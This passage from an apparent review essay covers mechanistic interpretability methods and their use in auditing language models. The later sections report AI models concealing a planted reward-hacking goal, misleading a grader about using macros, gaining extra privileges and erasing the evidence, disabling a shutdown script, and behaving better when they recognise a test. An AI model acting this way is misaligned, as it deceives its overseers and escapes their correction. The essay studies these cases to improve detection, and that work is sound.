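where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and e the number of features per layer divided by d. Going from 18 layers to 36 multiplies the size by 3.7, where single-layer transcoders would only double. For a Google model with 9 billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list only three uses beyond the original papers, one of them a 2026 analysis of how models represent several languages. They blame the scarcity on the difficulty of training these transcoders at scale. Other researchers have proposed graphs that account for attention, which would address the worst gap, but the joint review noted that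 nobody had yet reproduced them on open models.

### From single prompts to general knowledge

The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A trace records what a program did on one run. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show the model's general method for addition.

Some findings do carry over to other contexts. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also fired on volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the team replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's predicted year changed to 1998. The team also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right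 language each time, although the replacement features had to be set to about six times their natural strength.

A single graph also depends heavily on its prompt. Of the 27 multilingual features in that study, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, a problem inherited from sparse autoencoders. Researchers deal with this specificity by grouping features by hand, so whether two prompts count as sharing a mechanism depends partly on their choice of groups.

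One way around this is to ignore prompts and read the transcoder's weights directly, checking how strongly each feature's output matches what a later feature responds to. But with millions of features, many pairs match by chance even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable picture by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and could then see the lookup features feeding more general features for the sum. This worked because they could list every problem, which is also possible for S₅ but not for poetry.

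In the poetry study, the team formed a hypothesis from the rabbit couplet, then tested it on 25 random poems. This gave them a success rate, which no single graph could provide and which another group could check on another model. Much of the published work stops at the hypothesis. Researchers have returned more often to the comparison of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and others first worked out a circuit for it in GPT-2 with older methods, and Dunefsky's and Goodfire's teams each later studied it with transcoders. Goodfire found features that respond only to a narrow range of years, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The team attributed the narrowness to the way sparse transcoders represent a computation, and suggested that graphs from many different years might give a more general account of the circuit.

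## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor, and biology as a model

The researchers who traced Claude's internal steps called their work biology, and Sharkey claims that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience. It is hard to tell how well neuroscientists' methods work on brains, because nobody knows the right answers. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried the methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

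### Lesions and tuning curves on a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and several other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough that a simulation of the chip could run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours.

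Jonas and Kording first lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors in the chip.) Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game may need as it starts up and another may not. A neuroscientist who saw only the lesion results might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. The results are causal and correct, but they would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

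Jonas and Kording next treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, much as some neurons in the visual system do. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed had a direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

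Other standard analyses gave similar results:

- Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, a test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, correctly found that the chip's registers (its small stores of data) affect its accumulator (the store for results). In Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
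- A method that compressed all the activity into six components found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but finding them does not explain how the chip processes information.

An engineering student would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, for example to add the contents of two registers. The adder is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses revealed this cycle or identified an adder.

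### What the chip implies for ablation

Ablating an attention head is a lesion, and it has the same weakness. If GPT-2 small fails at the indirect-object task without a certain head, we learn that the task needs the head, but not what the head does. Merullo's team found that most of the heads that copy the right name also copy the right colour in a different task, so calling them "indirect-object heads" would repeat the mistake of calling transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". Forcing a transistor on also resembles zero ablation, because both may give later parts unusual input.

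Jonas and Kording had the microprocessor's complete wiring diagram, could record every transistor and could manipulate the chip in any way they liked, but this access alone was not enough for their methods to explain how it worked. Interpretability researchers often reply that they are much better placed than neuroscientists because they can read every weight, rerun any input and intervene exactly, but Jonas and Kording could do nearly all of this too.

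They thought a better choice of behaviour would have helped. Starting up a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and they ran no simpler programs of their own. The lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can study narrow behaviours like this. Wang's team compared prompts that differed only in their names, and the networks that learned S₅ only multiplied group elements. Researchers can also replace information instead of destroying it. When Anthropic's team exchanged Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is a kind of evidence that lesioning single transistors could not provide.

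So the reply works well for carefully controlled experiments but is much weaker for ablations scored on ordinary text, where a language model uses many mechanisms at once. Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, as Miller's team did with transformers compiled from known programs.

### The case for describing first

Olah and his colleagues argued in *Zoom In* for a natural science of neural networks. They compared their work to early microscopy, which revealed cells and so made cell biology possible. People learned that plants consist of cells by looking, not by deducing it from a theory, and they described many kinds of cell before anyone could say what all cells had in common.

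Jonas and Kording's results support both sides here. They wrote that better theories would have helped, because they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. But they also pointed out that there are an enormous number of possible models of the brain, and that guessing a model and testing it works only if the truth is simple enough to guess. Otherwise, researchers have to find the parts before they can theorise about them.

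Several interpretability findings came about this way. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one by one in recurrent networks, an older type of language model, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Stander's team came upon cosets in much the same way.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied the way biologists study organisms. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but its working organisation emerges during training, so the architecture doesn't reveal it. They contrast this biological approach with methods that explain one decision at a time, for instance by marking which parts of an input mattered most.

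Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. It classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Marking the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers studying the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. The case illustrates well what description can achieve, but it concerns one weakness in one model. Kästner and Crook want an account of how a whole system works, and accept that it would take much more time and labour. The language model studies described so far are far from providing such an account.

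### Lazebnik's radio and Marr's levels

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik doubted that experiments of this kind add up to understanding. His 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?" imagines biologists applying their usual methods to a radio. In Brown's retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, which is enough to build another radio. A biologist collects a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each, and reports that its loss causes a statistically significant buzz. The biologist could continue this way for years without ever producing the diagram.

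According to Jonas and Kording, Lazebnik thought that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. A few interpretability results meet this standard. Merullo's team used the circuit for one task to repair GPT-2 medium's performance on another, and Cammarata's team wrote working curve detectors by hand. But an engineer fixing a radio has an advantage over interpretability researchers, because a resistor does the same job in every radio, while an attention head's role can change with the prompt. Researchers also have no agreed list of standard parts.

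A related objection comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that understanding a system means answering questions at three levels. Jonas and Kording credit the scheme to Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Nanda's addition network has an answer at each level:

1. *Computational:* what problem does the system solve? It adds two numbers modulo 113.
2. *Algorithmic:* what procedure does it follow, and on what representations? It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.
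3. *Implementational:* how do the physical parts carry out the procedure? Particular attention heads and neurons multiply the sines and cosines.

The levels are partly independent. The clock and pizza networks solve the same problem by different algorithms, so we can know what a network computes without knowing how. Facts about the parts also do not establish what they are for. Wang's team could measure the effect of the negative name movers but had to guess at their purpose. The lesion study of the chip produced thousands of facts about its implementation but none about its algorithm.

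Under Marr's scheme, researchers can start with the parts, but a catalogue of features and heads is incomplete until someone can say what problem they solve together.

### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

Researchers can also get beyond a catalogue by borrowing a theory to guide what they look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. People can report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

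The team, at Anthropic, worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It began by looking for whatever the model is ready to put into words. Let h(ℓ,t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it alters the final layer's vector at that position and every later position t′. The team measured this effect on 1,000 prompts and averaged:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t.

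Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then converting the result into word scores as the model's last step does, gives a ranked list of words. The team called this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging is essential because the same activation would favour different words in different contexts. An activation that represents spiders makes "8" more likely in a question about the number of legs on a web-spinning animal, but the average over contexts should bring out "spider" itself. The method gives each word its own direction, and the team called the set of activations that a few such directions can combine to form the J-space.

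They then tested five properties that the theory assigns to conscious access:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the J-space | It says it thought of rugby |
| Control | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" tops the list in several middle layers |
| Reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changes from 8 to 6; such swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts |
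| Broadcast | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capital, language and continent | The answers follow the swap in this example, and in 76 of 192 trials overall |
| Selectivity | Swap Spanish for French in questions about a Spanish passage | It says the passage is French but continues it in Spanish |

The result on report is the least surprising, because the team defined the J-space by its effect on the model's words. That definition doesn't guarantee the other results. The broadcast result is mixed, since most swaps failed at normal strength and just over half succeeded at double strength.

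The language test left a gap in the evidence for selectivity. The team changed only the tokens of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish simply by reading the passage. A second test closed that gap. Claude tracks the length of each line so that it can break lines in the right place. When the team altered this count in the J-space at every position, the model gave a different answer to a question about the line's length (65 instead of 46) but still broke its lines where it had before.

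The team also removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a band of layers. Sonnet could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage, but with the strongest version of the ablation its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. This loosely fits the theory's division between automatic and deliberate processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a task as automatic if the model can still do it after the ablation, but on that definition the prediction could never fail. A stricter test would sort the tasks into automatic and deliberate beforehand. Translation would be hard to sort, because the ablation damaged it badly but fluent bilinguals often do it with little effort.

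Workspace theorists also expect "ignition", an abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee's team fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The whole activation switched, and the part in the J-space was only somewhat quicker to do so, so the sharpening may be something middle layers do in general.

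The workspace should also have a small capacity. About 25 word directions were active at once, but many represented aspects of one idea. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, with one or two in any single layer.

### How others responded

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude resembles the brain in function, not in architecture. They found no sealed-off processors competing for the workspace, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. The team took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

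Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, called the finding a landmark. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote that swapping the contents of a workspace "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also listed differences, including Claude's lack of a body and lasting memories of events.

Their most useful contribution was a set of further tests taken from experiments on people, some of which Gurnee's team ran. In one, a passage hinted at France without naming it, and the model had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but when it had to avoid the name, it failed about five times as often. In another, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with distracting words in between. In preliminary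 results, removing the J-space hurt the model's predictions when the two words were far apart, but not when they were adjacent. This exchange comes close to puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, since the experiments came from the theory and both sides knew what a positive result would look like.

Dehaene and Naccache are not neutral judges of the result, because it supports their own theory and they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team. They also admit that critics could use it to argue that a global workspace is not enough for consciousness, since Claude has one and is obviously not conscious. Dehaene and Naccache reject this argument because they doubt that there is anything more to explain once the processing is understood. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about this. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer that includes a small reproduction on an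 open model, concludes that the work shows neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

Other researchers can check the measurements. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic commissioned, and replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

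It is harder to establish that the workspace theory is right. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the findings also fit rival theories of consciousness, but argue that the rivals give researchers far less idea of what to look for. That is a good reason to borrow the theory, though it doesn't show that language models work the way the theory describes.

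## Predictions and practical uses: hidden goals and awareness of being tested

A company about to release a model needs to know whether the model pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it, and whether it behaves well only when it detects a test. These questions are more urgent for the company than whether Claude has anything like the brain's workspace, which mainly concerns theorists. Interpretability researchers have worked on both hidden goals and test awareness. Their successes could support the field's claim to maturity as correct predictions or as practical uses, and the two are easy to confuse.

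The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who developed his view of science partly in reply to Kuhn, judged a research programme by its novel predictions. A programme is progressive if its theories predict unexpected facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if researchers only adjust its theories afterwards to fit the facts already found. One of his examples is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's mechanics to calculate that a comet would return around the end of 1758. It came back more or less on schedule.

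A correct prediction can support a theory even if it has no practical use, as with the comet. A useful technique can work even if its users are wrong about why. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Correct predictions also vary in how strongly they support a theory. Stander's team made several from the coset account of S₅, but Wu's team got similar results from a network for which that account was false.

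### A goal hidden on purpose

It is hard to practise finding hidden goals on ordinary models, because nobody knows which goals are there to find. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one into a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked:

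1. The model read a large body of text that included invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Auditors who knew none of this then investigated the model. They could win only by identifying the goal behind its odd behaviors, not by listing the behaviors alone. The goal was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors.

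Auditors could find the hidden goal, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the early experiments depended on access to the model's training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admired the study but similarly objected that a small part of the data was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team doubted that this would work on a real hidden goal.

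Later experiments support the complaint. When Bricken and others gave the job to AI agents in 2025, the agents could win with an SAE trained on data that included the fake documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may mostly have helped them search for incriminating text. In Fraser-Taliente's version of the audit, agents that could search the early training data did well without any interpretability tool, because they searched for "reward model" and quickly found the Oxford study.

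### Subtracting awareness of a test

A model that recognises an audit creates a different problem. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The DeepMind team, which describes the case, attributes the drop to the model being better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. The method takes two prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

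v = h(test prompt) − h(ordinary prompt).

While the model worked through an evaluation, the researchers subtracted a vector v, scaled by a strength α, from each activation h. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the simple vector.

The result was useful because it showed Anthropic that the 0% score could not be trusted. It is less clear what the 8% measures, because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then cause the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but calls it an important confounder to check.

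I would worry more about how researchers choose the vector. Several candidates completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to commit blackmail, one of the behaviours under test, so Lindsey's team had to keep exploring. Perhaps those vectors suppressed the mentions but not the awareness. But if researchers keep trying vectors until the model misbehaves, they may eventually pick one that induces misbehaviour. As the DeepMind team says, researchers should choose vectors by how well they suppress awareness, without considering the misalignment rate.

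If awareness of being tested was masking the model's misbehaviour, a test realistic enough to fool the model should reveal the misbehaviour without any steering. This is a prediction in Lakatos's sense, but it is hard to check because models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making such a test.

### Putting activations into words

Both problems would be easier if researchers could read activations directly. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are meant to let them do this. An NLA works like an SAE but describes activations in English instead of with a dictionary of directions.

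1. A verbaliser, which is a copy of the model under study, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages describing it.
2. A reconstructor, a copy of the same model cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

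The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. If activations lie a squared distance of 1 from their average and the reconstructions miss by 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model and added a penalty for drifting from that style. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes turned into gibberish while the score kept rising.

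The team then repeated the hidden-goal audit with AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the results for agents without access to the training data. These agents found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

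This is the clearest evidence that reading activations adds something to a hidden-goal audit, but there are reasons for caution. The team had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though it checked the new rules against its own judgement of 22 reports and then froze them. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on later layers did not mention reward models. Finally, the verbaliser began as a copy of the doctored model, so it had its own implicit knowledge of the Oxford study and may have supplied some of the answer from memory. That possibility doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants the motive, but it weakens the claim that the NLA read the motive from the activation.

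### What auditors found in real models

The best result by Lakatos's standard came from a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote a word of it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. From this the team guessed that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their replies stayed in the original language, and it later found such data.

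The search could have found nothing, so this was a real prediction, and it pointed to a cause that a developer can fix. But the team did not compare its auditors with others who had only the transcripts, and an experienced engineer might have guessed the cause from those.

NLA descriptions have also suggested motives for misbehaviour. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used macros against its instructions and added a line to its script saying that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead the grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of the same model devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, it did so to avoid detection. The paper also cites cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which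 the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each of Opus 4.6's replies and counted the model as aware of being tested if the NLA's description of any position indicated a test. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. On a blackmail scenario, however, this method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 positions missed the relevant sentences.

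The measure rose when the team steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

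### Descriptions of things that are not there

Šekrst and Geld object more broadly that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. Similarly, a postman can find "the haunted house on Mill Lane" even if the house isn't haunted. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also finds that the reconstruction test does not penalise false additions. Descriptions from an early verbaliser by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

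NLAs can invent details. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than isolated ones. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and checks its conclusions by other means. But it could measure reliability only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Nobody has a similar check for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

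Another suspicion is that a verbaliser just rewrites the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a good test of this on models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, yet the descriptions named it at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalisers had trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secret in training, as the verbaliser in the hidden-goal audit could have. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the secret for most such models by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. A secret word is much simpler than a motive, but these results show that the descriptions can carry information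 about what a model conceals.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Some of their auditing scores also peaked early and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Researchers working on SAEs had already found that better reconstruction does not always make a tool more useful.

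### Comparisons with simpler methods

The audits described so far concern one planted goal and a few incidents. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right.

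| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that worked best did not look inside the model. Tools that did look inside raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced. They did not test NLAs, so the two audits don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that anyone who credits interpretability with a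 successful audit should first check what varied prompting would have found.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. AI agents had to predict the outcomes of experiments like this from a transcript and a proposed edit. Some agents could also use SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

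None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal connection in 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because an agent that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result counts against the idea that a readable account of a model's activations already lets people predict what it will do. It doesn't count against methods that intervene, such as activation patching or swaps like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". The types of tool they tested had helped in audits of models with planted behaviour, which may be easier to detect than behaviour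 that arises naturally.

### Proxy tasks or full understanding

In December 2025, the DeepMind team used the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for a new research programme. It had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim, partly because progress was disappointing. SAEs left persistent errors, and self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team now starts with an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. It then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

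Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was about to shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix this, and once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The prediction required no access to the model's internals.

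In his reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares testing a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time, which gives scattered and sometimes misleading clues. A proper debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. Understanding would matter most when behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, for instance about whether a model is scheming. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, but nobody knows why the Sonnet vector works.

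One commenter answered that full understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and anyone claiming to understand one part would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere. Another defended Gao on different grounds, arguing that optimising against a warning signal found inside a model makes the model more likely to hide it, while a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause.

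Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard that does not require choosing between these programmes. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings inform decisions outside interpretability, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The indirect-object circuit and its automated successor score low on both, although Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory work essential. Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit scores high on both. Their checklist also asks researchers to beat standard baselines such as prompting, which many of the tools in *AuditBench* failed to do.

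The worry about all such standards is that they can lead researchers to neglect understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra time and computing, but the results are judged on the same metric as methods that don't require this work. Only projects that improve the metric survive, and nobody separately evaluates what they revealed about the model. The DeepMind team's classification gives this worry some support, since it describes the Sonnet steering as work with model internals and not as interpretability.

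The team's partial answer is that a proxy task can be a prediction. If refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, then removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can check. Such a test is close to Lakatos's standard and would reward understanding. The team also warns against optimising a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

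Another commenter on the DeepMind essay objected to planning itself, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin forecasting the effects of their theories before inventing them. The team concedes that undirected curiosity may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about how much to allow. It recommends following a curiosity for about two weeks, then looking for a task that could validate it. The Sonnet steering did not follow this plan. By the team's account, it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the measurable task came afterwards.

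## Shared tools, training and benchmarks, compared with other alignment agendas

Spending two weeks following a curiosity is only practical if the tools already exist. Interpretability researchers share many tools, and most of them are free.

### The common equipment

TransformerLens, the library Yin and Steinhardt used to score induction heads, runs a language model on a text and returns its internal activations. According to its instructions, this takes three lines of Python for GPT-2 small. Early versions used a single implementation of the transformer for every model, so the same analysis code worked on all of them, but according to the TransformerLens migration guide, developers had to reimplement each new architecture to fit. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, loads models differently and keeps their original weights by default, so its activations match those of the models' standard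 releases.

TransformerLens (2026) lists 48 supported architectures and 9,000 models. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, on Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a page where he reports to the project's donors. These figures measure how many models the software can open, not how many people use it. Meyer also reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of that year, which is a short time for a tool that so many papers rely on.

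Two other libraries are SAELens, which trains and loads sparse autoencoders, and nnsight, which lets researchers intervene on models too large for their own computers. The nnsight project hosts some of these models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

Few groups could afford to train a full set of SAEs for a large model, so ready-made collections matter too. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and the earlier collection for Gemma 2 remains available. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after the company's interpretability team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Researchers who study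 the same dictionary can compare results directly, but they also share its faults, such as an entry that has absorbed part of another.

Neuronpedia, the website that hosts attribution graphs, puts many of these resources in a browser, where visitors can also steer models and read natural language descriptions of activations. In January 2026 it announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF, the project behind nnsight. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced circuit tracing that includes attention, which Anthropic's original graphs treated as fixed.

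### What a newcomer can do in a week

Many people learn the methods from ARENA, a free programming course with interpretability tutorials by Callum McDougall. Someone who already knows Python and linear algebra could do a version of each of these exercises in a week, most of them with ARENA's help:

1. Write a small transformer like GPT-2 from scratch.
2. Run GPT-2 small on a repeated sequence of random tokens and find the induction heads.
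3. Patch activations on the indirect-object task and see which heads carry the answer.
4. Load a published SAE, choose an entry and read the texts that activate it most strongly.
5. Make a steering vector. Collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other, add the difference to the residual stream as the model writes, and have another model rate how happy the results are.

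Experienced researchers allow up to a month for the basics, followed by practice projects of one to five days. This is quick for scientific training. Like Kuhn's physics students, newcomers learn from solved problems, such as how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John. These exercises train people well because the answers are already known, but students can also adopt one paper's methods out of habit. For example, a student who reproduces Wang's faithfulness score will not discover how much it depends on Wang's procedure.

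### A common benchmark

Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare methods under one procedure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on MIB in which four teams submitted ten methods. The benchmark standardises several of the choices that Miller's team found to matter so much, such as which contrasting prompt goes with each input. Its tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Part of the test data is secret, and the secret indirect-object prompts use names that are not in the public ones. The four models range from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the organisers used only combinations of model and task in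 which the model gets at least 75% of answers right.

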